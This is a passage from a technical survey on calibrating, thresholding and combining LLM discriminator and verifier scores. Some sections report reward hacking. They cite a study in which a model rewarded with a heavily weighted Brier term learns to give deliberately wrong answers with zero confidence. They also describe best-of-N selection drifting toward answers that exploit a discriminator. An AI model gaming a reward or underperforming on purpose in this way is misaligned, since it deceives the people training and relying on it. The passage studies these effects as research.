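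Histogram binning gives all the candidates in a bin the same score, and it can reverse the order of two bins if the higher one contains a smaller share of correct examples. Binarising is the coarsest case, with two bins scored 0 and 1 instead of by their observed shares of correct examples. The next table uses the earlier example of 1,000 candidates that scored 0.95, 0.70 or 0.10, with a threshold of 0.5. In that example, 390 of the 600 candidates above the threshold are correct, as are 60 of the 400 below it.

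| Form of score | Values | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.95, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.215 | 0.77 |
| Three bins, observed shares | 0.70, 0.55, 0.15 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.77 |
| Two bins, observed shares | 0.65, 0.65, 0.15 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.74 |
| Binarised | 1, 1, 0 | 0.27 | 0.270 | 0.74 |

Merging the top two bins lowers AUC somewhat but barely affects the Brier score. Binarising worsens the Brier score mostly by using 1 and 0 where the evidence supports 0.65 and 0.15. This difference doesn't affect a system that sorts one list, because both two-bin versions give the same order. It does matter when a system adds scores, because a "yes" from this discriminator adds 1 more than a "no" in the binarised version, but only 0.50 more with the observed shares.

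With more than two classes, temperature scaling preserves the order of the options within each question, but it can change which question has the more confident answer. Dividing the logits by T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so they sum to one. The table applies T = 2 to two questions with three options each.

| Question | Probabilities before | Top probability before | Top probability after |
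|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Second | 0.72, 0.14, 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

The second question's top probability falls more because softening raises the probabilities of two moderately likely alternatives, while the first question has only one. This can't happen with two options, because the top probability determines the other.

### When recalibration changes a decision

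Applying the same increasing function to every query's scores preserves the order of candidates within and across queries. It can still change the result when a system uses the size of the scores, for example by adding the scores from two discriminators.

Suppose two discriminators make independent errors and half of all candidates are correct, so that a system can add their log-odds. Candidate X gets log-odds of 4 from the first and −1 from the second, while candidate Y gets 1 from both. X wins by 3 to 2. If the first discriminator's logits are four times too large, temperature scaling reduces them to 1 for X and 0.25 for Y, and Y wins by 1.25 to 0. Temperature has the same effect in pairwise ranking, where it determines how much a judge's confident win counts.

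Changing the order across queries requires a map that uses information about the query. Kweon and colleagues describe two users of a recommendation system, one with a 30% chance of liking the third item on their list and the other with a 90% chance. A correction that varies by user but not by item can account for this difference without reordering either list, much as MLPlatt's correction varies by search phrase.

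The size of a score also matters when it is used as a reward for training another model. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a small language model on mathematics by sampling eight answers to each problem and subtracting their average reward from each answer's reward. This cancels any constant added to all eight rewards but preserves their scale, so an answer 0.4 above average has four times the influence of one 0.1 above average.

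The reward came from their own company's 26-billion-parameter discriminator, which they had recalibrated with Platt scaling on answers from other models. Its ECE was 0.074 over 25,600 answers sampled during training, compared with 0.141 for a conventional judge built on the same language model and recalibrated in the same way. The trained model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as with rewards from the answer key. They have only partial evidence that the better-calibrated reward trains a better model than the conventional judge does. On problems that the small model mostly failed, the discriminator's average score was 0.28 although only 17% of the answers were correct, because the frozen Platt parameters did not account for the lower base rate.

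### Transformations that need few or no labels

Without labels, a system can make scores easier to combine, but it can't turn them into calibrated probabilities. The simplest option is to replace each score with its rank within the query. With N candidates, the one in position k gets (N − k)/(N − 1), so the best gets 1 and the worst gets 0. This removes a reward model's arbitrary offset C(x) and its scale. Suppose one reward model scores three answers 12, 3 and 2, while another scores them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. Adding the raw rewards gives 12.2, 3.5 and 2.4, which is the same order as the first model's scores. Adding the ranks gives 1, 1.5 and 0.5, so the second answer wins.

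Ranks also discard how far the first reward model put one answer ahead of the others, which may have been its most useful information. They can't be compared across queries either, because the best of ten bad answers still gets rank 1.

Clamping replaces scores below a lower limit or above an upper limit with that limit. This stops one extreme score from dominating a sum. For example, a probability of 0.999999 contributes log-odds of 13.8, but clamping it to 0.99 reduces this to 4.6. Scores beyond the same limit become ties, while scores between the limits keep their order. For a saturated judge, such as Gemma on Gulati and Wunder's school problems, clamping at 0.02 and 0.98 would come close to binarising the scores.

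A saturating function compresses large scores without creating ties, except through rounding. One example is the log-sigmoid ln σ(r − r_ref), where r is a candidate's reward and r_ref is the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt. This function gives the logarithm of the predicted probability that the candidate beats the reference. Subtracting r_ref removes the offset C(x), and the curve flattens once the candidate is clearly better than the reference. Raising r − r_ref from −3 to −1 adds 1.74 to the result, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds 0.04.

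This matters when a system adds rewards for different qualities. Adding log-sigmoids is equivalent to multiplying the chances of beating the reference. In the first section's example, adding raw rewards gave a tie, but adding log-sigmoids would rank the answer with 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness higher. The method requires a reference answer for each prompt but no labels, and any error in the scale of the rewards carries over to the transformed scores.

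### Soft and hard labels in Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), training a reward model on soft labels, which were a judge's normalised probabilities, gave much better results than training it on hard labels of 0 and 1. The judge was a pretrained language model that used one of 16 written principles to choose the less harmful of two responses to a conversation. It labelled 182,831 comparisons this way. The paper suggests that soft labels worked better because the judge's probabilities were already fairly well calibrated, as is common for pretrained models answering multiple-choice questions.

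The researchers also tried a post-trained judge that wrote out its reasoning first. Its probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning usually stated which response to prefer. Clamping them between 20% and 80% improved the results slightly, and clamping them between 40% and 60% improved them further. Nearly every label must then have been 0.4 or 0.6, which is still a binary label but has a different effect on the reward model. With a label of t, log loss is lowest when the difference between the two rewards is

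ln(t/(1 − t)).

The best difference between the rewards is 0.41 for a label of 0.6, 1.39 for 0.8 and 4.6 for 0.99. For a label of 1 there is no finite best difference, so training keeps pushing the rewards apart. That probably explains why the final model learned to give more extreme responses when the labels were not clamped. However, the comparisons between kinds of label were qualitative, and the 40% to 60% range was not chosen by measuring how often the judge was right.

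Later work supports soft labels in some settings but does not repeat this experiment. *RE-PO* (2025) argues that training on hard preference labels gets worse as more of the labels are wrong, and replaces the hard labels with estimated confidences. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists averaging a judge's repeated verdicts as one way to get a soft score, which is the approach described earlier for judges that write out their reasoning.

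### Training with proper scoring rules

Hard labels don't have to produce extreme probabilities. The result depends on how training scores each prediction. Strictly proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score and log loss, favour the true probability. Suppose a model states probability c, the outcome y is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the reward is 1 − (c − y)². The expected reward is

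1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²,

which is highest at c = p. Each label is 0 or 1, but the best prediction is the share of labels that are 1.

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train judges that state the probability that one response is better than another. Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the labels while playing randomly chosen personas. One training set had 5,000 pairs of responses with ten labels each, which gave soft labels. The other had 50,000 pairs with one hard label each. The table shows the results for a judge based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Agreement is the share of test pairs on which the judge preferred the same response as most of Gemini's labels.

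| Method | Agreement | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, untrained | 80.7% | 0.129 |
| Token probabilities with temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.083 |
| Fine-tuning on soft labels | 83.1% | 0.097 |
| Reinforcement learning on hard labels, Brier reward | 87.1% | 0.088 |
| Reinforcement learning on hard labels, log reward | 85.5% | 0.114 |

Temperature scaling gave the lowest ECE with a single parameter, but it can't change which response the judge prefers. Training with the Brier reward improved both measures. For a smaller Qwen2.5 judge, that reward also gave the lowest ECE, 0.102 compared with 0.153 for temperature scaling. The advantage of hard labels over soft ones may come from having ten times as many pairs, or from reinforcement learning itself. Because all the labels came from Gemini, the results don't show how well the judges would agree with people.

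A proper scoring rule can go wrong when the model produces the answer as well as the confidence. Suppose the answer has probability p of being correct and the model states c = p. Under the Brier reward −(c − y)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is −p(1 − p). This is highest when p is 0 or 1, so the model can get the maximum by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Adding a reward of 1 for correctness raises the expected reward to p², so an answer that is more likely to be correct always has a higher expected reward. But if the Brier term has a weight of 2, the expected reward is 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and one half. On hard questions, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence then gets a higher expected reward than a real attempt.

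Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this behaviour in practice in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions about supplied documents, and made some questions harder by removing documents at random.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
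| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With the double weight, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The same reward hardly changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. Rewarding correctness plus an equally weighted Brier term largely preserved accuracy. On the first mathematics set, it also produced well-calibrated confidence, whereas rewarding correctness alone left the model overconfident.

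A discriminator that only judges answers written by another model can't exploit this loophole, because its output doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. This is why Li and colleagues could use the Brier reward alone without harming agreement.

Rewarding matches with individual answers causes a different problem when people disagree, because it favours always predicting the most common answer. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model to predict how people answer opinion surveys. They measured the distance between predicted and actual answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The divergence was 0.066 before training. A log-score reward reduced it to 0.046, but a reward for matching one person's answer raised it to 0.104. Even a calibrated prediction of 50% can't show whether two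 groups firmly disagree or everyone is unsure.

### An audit on new data

Proper scoring rules reward calibration on the training data, but this doesn't guarantee calibration on other data. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested this with two families of models that take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. Laya is an open-weight family whose training code uses several proper scoring rules. The company TypeSafe says calibration is a training goal for its model Jev, but has not published the reward.

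Jev was well calibrated on requests to a virtual assistant but not on the other tasks.

| Task | ECE of Jev |
|---|---|
| Assistant requests, Portuguese | 0.020 |
| News headlines | 0.076 |
| Real or fake news, Portuguese | 0.087 |
| Ratings of political claims | 0.162 |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 0.171 |

One version of Laya had an ECE of 0.232 on English assistant requests because its probabilities were too low. Temperature scaling with T = 0.40 reduced this to 0.022, but it also changed the order of some requests when ranked by confidence, as in the three-option example above. After temperature scaling, another version had an ECE of 0.045 on Portuguese requests overall, but 0.312 on those about dates and times.

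Temperature scaling does not work on Jev, which rounds its probabilities to two decimal places. About three quarters of its answers to assistant requests had a probability of exactly 1.00, which no temperature can change. In one Portuguese sample, 724 of the 728 answers with that score were correct. Histogram binning could replace 1.00 with the observed accuracy of 0.995.

Brom and Weigang also used labelled English requests to choose a cut-off for Jev above which at least 95% of answers should be correct. When they applied it to the same kind of requests in 51 other language versions, it met the target in only 8. Jev's ECE was at most 0.030 in every version, so good average calibration did not ensure that the cut-off would meet the target. In English, 96.2% of the accepted answers were correct, only 1.2 percentage points above the target. Every version in which accuracy fell by at least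 1.2 points missed the target.

A cut-off can also fail when the data haven't changed. A common rule picks the lowest cut-off at which the accepted answers in a labelled sample reach the target accuracy. Because it stops as soon as the estimate is high enough, the true accuracy is often slightly too low. The rule failed to meet the target reliably in 147 of 190 evaluations where the labelled and new examples came from the same population. A stricter procedure, Learn then Test, accepts a cut-off only if a statistical test at the 5% level rules out a true accuracy below the target. It succeeded in all 190 evaluations, but it needs more labels. Even if every accepted example is correct, it needs 59 accepted examples for a target of 95% and 299 for 99%.

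The guarantee holds only while new examples resemble the labelled ones. When Brom and Weigang tried a 99% target on assistant requests from another part of the same dataset, the accuracy of one Laya model fell from 97.5% to 96.5%, and cut-offs chosen by Learn then Test missed the target 30% of the time.

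## One discriminator: what a threshold discards and where it still helps

When one discriminator ranks one list, a threshold only ties candidates that fall on the same side of it and leaves the rest of the order unchanged. Binarising therefore improves the ranking only if the order it removes was worse than chance.

### What a threshold does to AUC

Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of correct candidates that pass the threshold, and TNR, the true negative rate, the share of wrong candidates that fail it. Draw one correct and one wrong candidate at random. The correct one wins outright if it passes and the wrong one fails. The two tie if both pass or both fail. Counting ties as half,

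AUC = TPR · TNR + ½ [TPR(1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR)TNR] = (TPR + TNR)/2.

Suppose the scores of correct and wrong candidates follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the means are 1.5 standard deviations apart. The raw score has an AUC of 0.856. The best threshold, halfway between the means, passes 77.3% of correct candidates and fails the same share of wrong ones, which lowers the AUC to 0.773. A threshold one standard deviation higher passes only 40.1% of correct candidates and fails 96.0% of wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.681.

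Ties account for the whole loss. If a share T of the correct–wrong pairs tie after binarising, and the raw score had put a share A of those pairs in the right order, then

change in AUC = T · (½ − A).

With the threshold at the midpoint, 35% of pairs tie. The raw score orders 73% of those pairs correctly and random tie-breaking gets 50%, so thresholding lowers accuracy across all pairs by about 0.08.

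The formula also shows how little information a verdict can contain. In Gulati and Wunder's tests, Qwen2.5's bare verdicts on school mathematics had an AUC of 0.582, so the share of correct solutions it approved and the share of wrong ones it rejected added up to only 1.16. If it had approved 99% of correct solutions, it would have rejected only 17% of wrong ones.

A threshold of 0.5 can be a poor choice even for a discriminator that ranks fairly well. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven small models could recognise security flaws in C and C++ code. Each model scored 71 vulnerable functions and 200 harmless ones. The last column below applies the formula to the published rates.

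| Model | Vulnerable functions above 0.5 | Harmless functions above 0.5 | AUC, raw score | AUC, cut at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-Decision-4B | 15% | 6% | 0.731 | 0.545 |
| xLAM-2, 1B | 73% | 32% | 0.773 | 0.705 |
| xLAM-2, 3B | 0% | 0% | 0.688 | 0.500 |
| Phi-4-mini | 79% | 50% | 0.666 | 0.645 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 99% | 84% | 0.672 | 0.575 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 34% | 23% | 0.561 | 0.555 |
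| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 17% | 19% | 0.599 | 0.490 |

Cutting scores at 0.5 made every model rank worse, but the size of the loss depended mostly on where 0.5 fell in the model's range of scores. Phi-4-mini and the smallest Granite Guardian ranked about equally well before the cut, yet one lost 0.02 and the other 0.10. The larger xLAM-2 never gave a score above 0.5, so the cut removed all the information in its scores. Thresholds fitted to each model would have kept more information.

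### The same loss on the ROC curve

For every threshold, an ROC curve plots the share of correct candidates that pass against the share of wrong candidates that pass. As the threshold falls, the curve runs from (0, 0), where nothing passes, to (1, 1), where everything does. The AUC is the area under the curve.

Binarising a score keeps only one point of its ROC curve. If ties are broken at random, straight lines connect that point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the area under those lines is (TPR + TNR)/2. Binarising therefore raises the AUC only if the area under the original curve is smaller than this.

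The slope of the ROC curve at a given score is that score's frequency among correct candidates divided by its frequency among wrong ones. If a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct, the slope falls from left to right. The curve is then concave, so it never dips below a straight line between two of its points, and no threshold can raise the AUC. A threshold can help only if, somewhere on the scale, higher scores mean a lower chance of being correct.

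### Choosing one answer from a list

For best-of-N, the top of the scale matters more than the rest, but with two answers the AUC still settles the matter. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, show that for a question with base rate π,

top-1 accuracy with two answers = π² + 2π(1 − π) · AUC.

Both answers are correct with probability π², and one is correct and the other wrong with probability 2π(1 − π).

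Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that as the list grows, the accuracy of the highest-scored answer approaches the share of correct answers at the very top of the scale. A system that binarises and breaks ties at random picks among all the answers that pass the threshold, so its accuracy approaches the share of those answers that are correct. On long lists, binarising therefore helps only if answers that pass are right more often than the top-scored answer.

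The earlier example of 1,000 candidates shows how this can happen. Of the 400 candidates that scored 0.95, 280 were correct. Suppose 50 of those 400 score 0.99 instead, and only 10 of the 50 are correct, because the other 40 exploit a weakness in the discriminator. The remaining 350 still score 0.95, and 270 of them are correct. The table shows top-1 accuracy when a system draws N answers independently from each population. The last column uses a threshold of 0.5 and is the same for both populations.

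| N | Highest score, original | Highest score, with exploits | Random pick among answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 58.2% | 57.2% | 57.0% |
| 4 | 67.0% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| 8 | 69.7% | 57.5% | 65.0% |
| 16 | 70.0% | 45.1% | 65.0% |
| 32 | 70.0% | 31.1% | 65.0% |

In the original population, the threshold lowers performance by up to 5 percentage points. With exploits, it raises performance by 7.5 points at eight answers and 34 points at 32. This gain can't be predicted from the AUC, which with exploits is still slightly higher for the raw score (0.746) than for the binarised score (0.742).

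Other repairs can work better than a threshold of 0.5, though. Clamping every score at 0.95 merges the exploits with the 350 good candidates just below them and returns accuracy with eight answers to 69.7%. Histogram binning would replace 0.99 with the observed share of 0.20, which would move the candidates scored 0.99 almost to the bottom and raise accuracy to 76.4%. But clamping requires only a suspicion that the highest scores are unreliable, while binning needs enough labelled examples from the top of the scale to reveal the reversal, and such examples are rare by definition.

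### When the highest scores mislead

A discriminator can put its highest-scored candidates in the wrong order just because the scores of wrong candidates vary more than those of correct ones. In the previous section's example with unequal spreads, the top-scored answer on a very long list is nearly always wrong, whereas a random pick among answers scoring above 1 would be right 73% of the time.

Searching through many candidates makes this more likely to matter, since a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare answer that the discriminator overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that ordinary best-of-N accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems rises and then falls as N grows. It builds on the view that the reward model overrates answers unlike its training data. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same rise and fall as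 inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. Dorner and colleagues limit that claim for answers that are simply right or wrong, proving that accuracy on a question can fall with larger N only if the discriminator's ROC curve is non-concave.

Testing on short lists can't rule the problem out. Dorner and colleagues also prove that almost any pattern of accuracy at small N is compatible with accuracy near 0 or near 1 at very large N. In one of their tests, several discriminators gave almost identical results on a GSM8K question with up to three answers, but diverged with more. The two populations in the table differ by one point at N = 2 and by 39 points at N = 32.

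Soft best-of-N hedges against scoring errors by choosing a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. When its parameter β is very large, it always takes the highest score, and when β is small, it picks almost uniformly. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that turn images and instructions into actions. As the number of candidates, N, grew, selection increasingly favoured actions with over-optimistic scores. With 75 candidates, a moderate β gave better outcomes than always taking the highest score. Binarising with random tie-breaking is a cruder hedge of the same kind, because it gives every candidate above the threshold an equal chance.

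Iyengar found that whether a graded score beats a yes-or-no verdict depends on the task. The comparison used two methods of selecting among answers from Llama 3.1 70B. One chose the answer with the highest score from Weaver, a system by Saad-Falcon and colleagues that combines many discriminators. The other chose at random among the answers that a language-model judge accepted.

| Questions | Highest score | Random pick among accepted answers |
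|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 86–93% | about 81% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | about 43% | 46–49% |

The science result fits the condition for binarising, but the two selectors used different discriminators, so it doesn't show that thresholding the Weaver score would have helped. It does show that selecting by the highest value of a detailed score can work worse than selecting by a single verdict.

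### Grades from a judge

A language-model judge can lose information before anyone applies a threshold if the system asks for only two labels or keeps only the most likely one. For example, a search system may ask a model whether a document is relevant to a query, yes or no, and rank documents by the probability of "Yes". *Beyond Yes and No* (2023) improved rankings by adding intermediate labels such as "Somewhat Relevant", or using a rating scale, and combining the likelihoods of the labels into one score. Using the likelihood of just one of the labels gave a similar gain, so the improvement did not come only from more precise estimates. Seeing the intermediate labels in the prompt may itself help the model separate documents, especially near the top of the list.

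The second problem arises when a judge rates answers on a scale. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares two ways of reading a judge's result: taking its most likely output, or averaging all the options, weighted by their probabilities. Four judges rated responses from 1 to 9 or compared them in pairs. Averaging agreed better with human preferences in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows results for two judges that rated each response separately, without written reasoning, on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses.

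| Judge | Accuracy, most likely rating | Accuracy, average rating | Pairs tied on most likely rating | Accuracy of average on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

Accuracy here gives half credit for a tie, so the formula for ties applies. For GPT-4o, it predicts a gain of 0.17 · (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points, and the observed gain was 4.0. For Llama, it predicts 6.7 points, and the observed gain was 7.1. Nearly all the benefit of averaging therefore came from breaking ties in both models.

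Even on a finer scale with 99 possible ratings, taking the judge's most likely rating left 20% of GPT-4o's pairs and 24% of Llama's tied. When the researchers instead rounded the average of the judge's distribution to the nearest whole number on the same scale, ties fell to 3% and 7%. Using the whole distribution therefore mattered more than the number of available ratings.

Written reasoning narrowed that distribution, as it did for the judges in the section on language models. It reduced the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. With reasoning, the accuracy of Llama's average rating fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. Reasoning helped the smaller judges when they had to name the better of two responses directly, so leaving it out is not always better.

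Averaging also improved best-of-N in *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026). A language model wrote five programs for each task, and each program had to combine several software tools. Choosing the program that the model itself rated highest succeeded on 65% of tasks for GPT-4.1 mini, 65% for GPT-4o and 62% for GPT-4.1. Using a probability-weighted average over 20 letter grades instead raised these rates to 70%, 66% and 68%. This method also changed the rating scale, so either change could have contributed. When the judge had a checklist written for the specific task, averaging added only 3, 1 and 0 percentage points.

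### Gates that accept or reject

A gate decides whether to use a candidate at all, so it needs a yes or a no. A good ranking can supply one. To choose a threshold from n labelled examples, a developer sorts them by score and tries the n + 1 possible cuts. Narasimhan and Agarwal prove that if a score's AUC falls short of the best possible by r, the best threshold on that score has an expected loss at most

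√(2π(1 − π)r)

above that of the best possible classifier, where π is the base rate. The loss is the one from the first section, with costs c and 1 − c for the two kinds of mistake. The guarantee is loose. With a base rate of one half and a shortfall of 0.02, the extra loss could be as high as 0.1. Choosing the threshold from a finite sample adds a further error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

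A gate can do harm when the system has no alternative to the answer it rejects. Iyengar examined an agent that repairs faults in real software and a language model that scores the repairs. A single attempt fixed 32.5% of the faults. Discarding repairs that scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, so the gate rejected 23% of the correct repairs. Rejecting a wrong repair gained nothing on this measure, because submitting nothing also counts as a failure. A gate would look better if submitting a wrong repair were worse than submitting nothing.

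A gate is more useful with more attempts, since another repair may pass when the first one fails. A planning method that Iyengar fitted to labelled examples used no gate for one attempt, a lenient gate for two, and a stricter one for four or more. On average, its choices succeeded 0.3 percentage points less often than the best choices in hindsight, compared with 2.6 points less often for a fixed threshold of 0.5.

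Changing the model that writes the answers can also make a threshold less reliable. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on mathematics answers from two sizes of Llama 3.1. For 16 of the 19, wrong answers from the larger Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from the smaller one. This pattern disappeared when the thresholds were set so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed. The larger model's wrong answers then passed more often for only 9 of the 19 reward models. This adjustment requires the raw scores. A fixed set of software tests returns only pass or fail, so it has no threshold to adjust. On a standard programming benchmark, the basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an older and weaker model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

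### A gate with the raw score behind it

A system can filter candidates with a gate and then rank those that pass by their raw scores. A gate that thresholds the same score reproduces the original ranking, but one that uses new information can improve it considerably.

In an early example, Chen, White and colleagues (*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, 2024) asked CodeLlama-13B, an open model now well behind the state of the art, to judge SQL queries. The score was the probability of "Yes". In 25 of the 50 mistakes they examined, the judge had preferred a query that could not run. They added a check that set the score of any such query to 0 and left all other scores unchanged.

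The table shows how often the correct program in a pair scored above the wrong one. Spider and Bird are two sets of database questions, and the mathematics problems required short Python programs.

| Task | Raw score | With the check | With the check and the program's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 58.2% | 78.7% | 83.6% |
| Bird | 49.4% | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| School mathematics | 62.2% | 64.5% | 70.6% |

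The check worked well on database queries because a query that can't run is certainly wrong. Moving failed queries to the bottom can't put a correct query below a wrong one, and ties among them are harmless because they are all wrong. But a gate that sometimes rejects correct candidates places each one it rejects below every wrong candidate that passes, and the raw scores applied after the gate can't reverse that.

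The improvement in pairs carried over to choosing among five queries per question on Bird, where adding the check and the program's output raised top-1 accuracy from 13.3% to 21.0%. A single query from the model was right 16.0% of the time, so choosing by the raw score had been less accurate than generating one query and using it.

Chen and colleagues also found that tied scores can make tree search fail. In this experiment they replaced the judge with a simulated one that had access to the right answers. Tree search built each query clause by clause, always extending the partial query with the highest score, while iterative correction wrote complete queries and revised the best one. On Bird, iterative correction correctly answered 25 questions that tree search got wrong. In 12 of them, tree search failed to pick the correct partial query when scores were tied. This could happen early in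 the search, when no correct query had yet appeared and every step scored 0. Overall, tree search answered 29.3% of the questions correctly and iterative correction 32.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Stopping rules

A system can also stop drawing answers as soon as one reaches a threshold, and return that answer. In the original population of 1,000 candidates, 40% score 0.95. Stopping at the first answer with that score takes 2.5 draws on average, and the returned answer is right 70% of the time. Best-of-N with four draws is right only 67.0% of the time. It always draws all N answers, even when the first one already has the highest possible score.

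Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any single question with a concave ROC curve, the stopping rule is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws. With enough draws, both approach the same accuracy. In their experiments, a small Qwen3 model answered mathematics problems and larger ones scored the answers. The stopping rule did better when draws were few, but its advantage vanished as the number of draws increased. The rule is awkward in practice because nobody knows in advance how many answers a question will need, and drawing them in parallel wastes some. The experiments capped the rule at 25 draws per question.

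A stopping rule needs reliable scores only above its threshold, while ranking needs the right order across the whole scale. LeVine and colleagues show the difference with RubricRefine, which writes a checklist from the available tools' documentation, scores a program against it from 1 to 10, and revises the program to fix the items it fails. It stops when a program scores 10, when revision no longer helps, or after five rounds.

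With Gemma 4 26B as both writer and judge, 87% of the programs that scored 10 were correct. Lower scores were in the wrong order, since 60% of programs scoring around 6 were correct but none of those scoring around 8 were. The stopping rule sends both groups back for revision. RubricRefine succeeded on 85% of tasks, while choosing the best of five programs with the same kind of checklist succeeded on 50%, no better than a single attempt.

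The disordered middle scores explain only part of that gap. On the hardest tasks, which involved planning trips, Gemma's single attempts were right 2% of the time, so a list of five programs rarely contained a correct one to rank first. Revision also changed the candidates. Among programs that scored 10, 87% of those from the revision process were correct, compared with only 77% of those written independently.

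Even a reliable top score can be misleading if the documentation is wrong, because the checklist comes from the documentation and a 10 means only that the program agrees with it. When LeVine and colleagues replaced the documented parameter names with wrong ones, GPT-4o succeeded on 60% of tasks without the checks and 42% with them. The system had rewritten correct programs to match the errors.

### Scores that only set the order of work

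When people or stronger models will check candidates anyway, the discriminator only has to determine which ones they check first. De Wachter and colleagues used this approach to search more than 4,000 software projects for security flaws. Conventional programs picked out suspicious functions, Intern-Decision-4B ranked them, and stronger models and people worked through each queue from the top. The search confirmed 187 flaws, counting only those that caused a reproducible crash.

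They had tried thresholds and found them fragile. A cut at 0.5 kept none of three promising functions from one search tool. A threshold that someone had rounded for publication dropped two of eight known flaws. Running the same model on different software changed the share of vulnerable functions above 0.5 from 20% to 15%, while the AUC stayed at 0.73. (Some queues did keep a low cut-off of 0.27 on a separate question, whether the code handles data from untrusted sources.)

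Ranking helped modestly in the fairest test, which used 75 publicly known flaws from other projects. Only 18 reached the model, because the earlier steps missed or dropped the rest. The model placed 16 of the 18 among the first 25 functions in their queues, compared with about 11 for a random order. On the researchers' own queues, the top ten places held 7.5 times as many confirmed flaws as in a random order. That figure is inflated because the researchers chose queues known to contain a flaw and reviewers had started from the top.

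Even in this ranking, the order meant little among functions that scored above 0.7. The ones that reviewers kept averaged 0.778 and the ones they discarded averaged 0.768, so treating them all as tied would have lost almost no information.

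## Combining several verifiers: votes or averages

Suppose three discriminators score two answers to the same question. (Researchers who combine discriminators usually call them verifiers.)

| Verifier | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Average score | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Votes at a threshold of 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The average picks B and the vote picks A. Binarising the scores helps if A is correct, because it stops one overconfident verifier from outweighing the others, but it hurts if B is correct, because it discards the only strong evidence. The scores are the same in both cases, so we can't choose a method from them alone. We also need to know whether a verifier with a wide margin is more reliable.

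The choice between A and B depends on how reliable the third verifier is. We again assume independent errors and a base rate of one half, so a system can add log-odds. If the first two verifiers are calibrated, together they favour A by 0.80. If the third is calibrated too, it favours B by 5.89, which easily outweighs them. But if it is overconfident, its scores should be converted to smaller log-odds. A and B tie when 60% of the answers it scores 0.95 are correct, along with 40% of those it scores 0.05. B is the better choice only if the third verifier is more reliable than that.

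Labelled examples can help us choose between averaging and voting, because each verifier's reliability diagram shows whether its verdicts are right more often when its scores are far from the threshold. If we have enough labels, we can recalibrate each verifier before adding log-odds, which makes their margins comparable. With fewer labels, clamping the scores is a compromise between averaging and voting. Clamping the scores in the table at 0.30 and 0.70 still picks B, by a total of 1.61 to 1.41, while clamping at 0.45 and 0.55 picks A, by 1.55 to 1.46.

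### How much a vote count loses or gains

Statisticians have studied a simple version of this choice. Suppose each verifier's score, measured from its threshold, is a common signal plus random noise. The signal is positive for a good candidate. We can average the scores, or count how many are above zero. The lecture notes *Asymptotic Comparisons of Tests* derive the efficiency of the count relative to the mean:

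efficiency = (2 · f(0) · σ)²,

where f(0) is the height of the noise distribution at its centre and σ is its standard deviation. An efficiency of 0.5 means that the count needs twice as many scores to detect a weak signal equally well. The count does well when f(0) is large, because many scores then lie close to the threshold and even a weak signal moves some of them across it. The mean does badly when σ is large, because a few extreme scores can swamp the signal.

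| Noise | Efficiency of the count | Votes that match 100 averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33 | 300 |
| Normal | 2/π = 0.64 | 157 |
| Logistic | 0.82 | 122 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.62 | 62 |
| Laplace | 2 | 50 |
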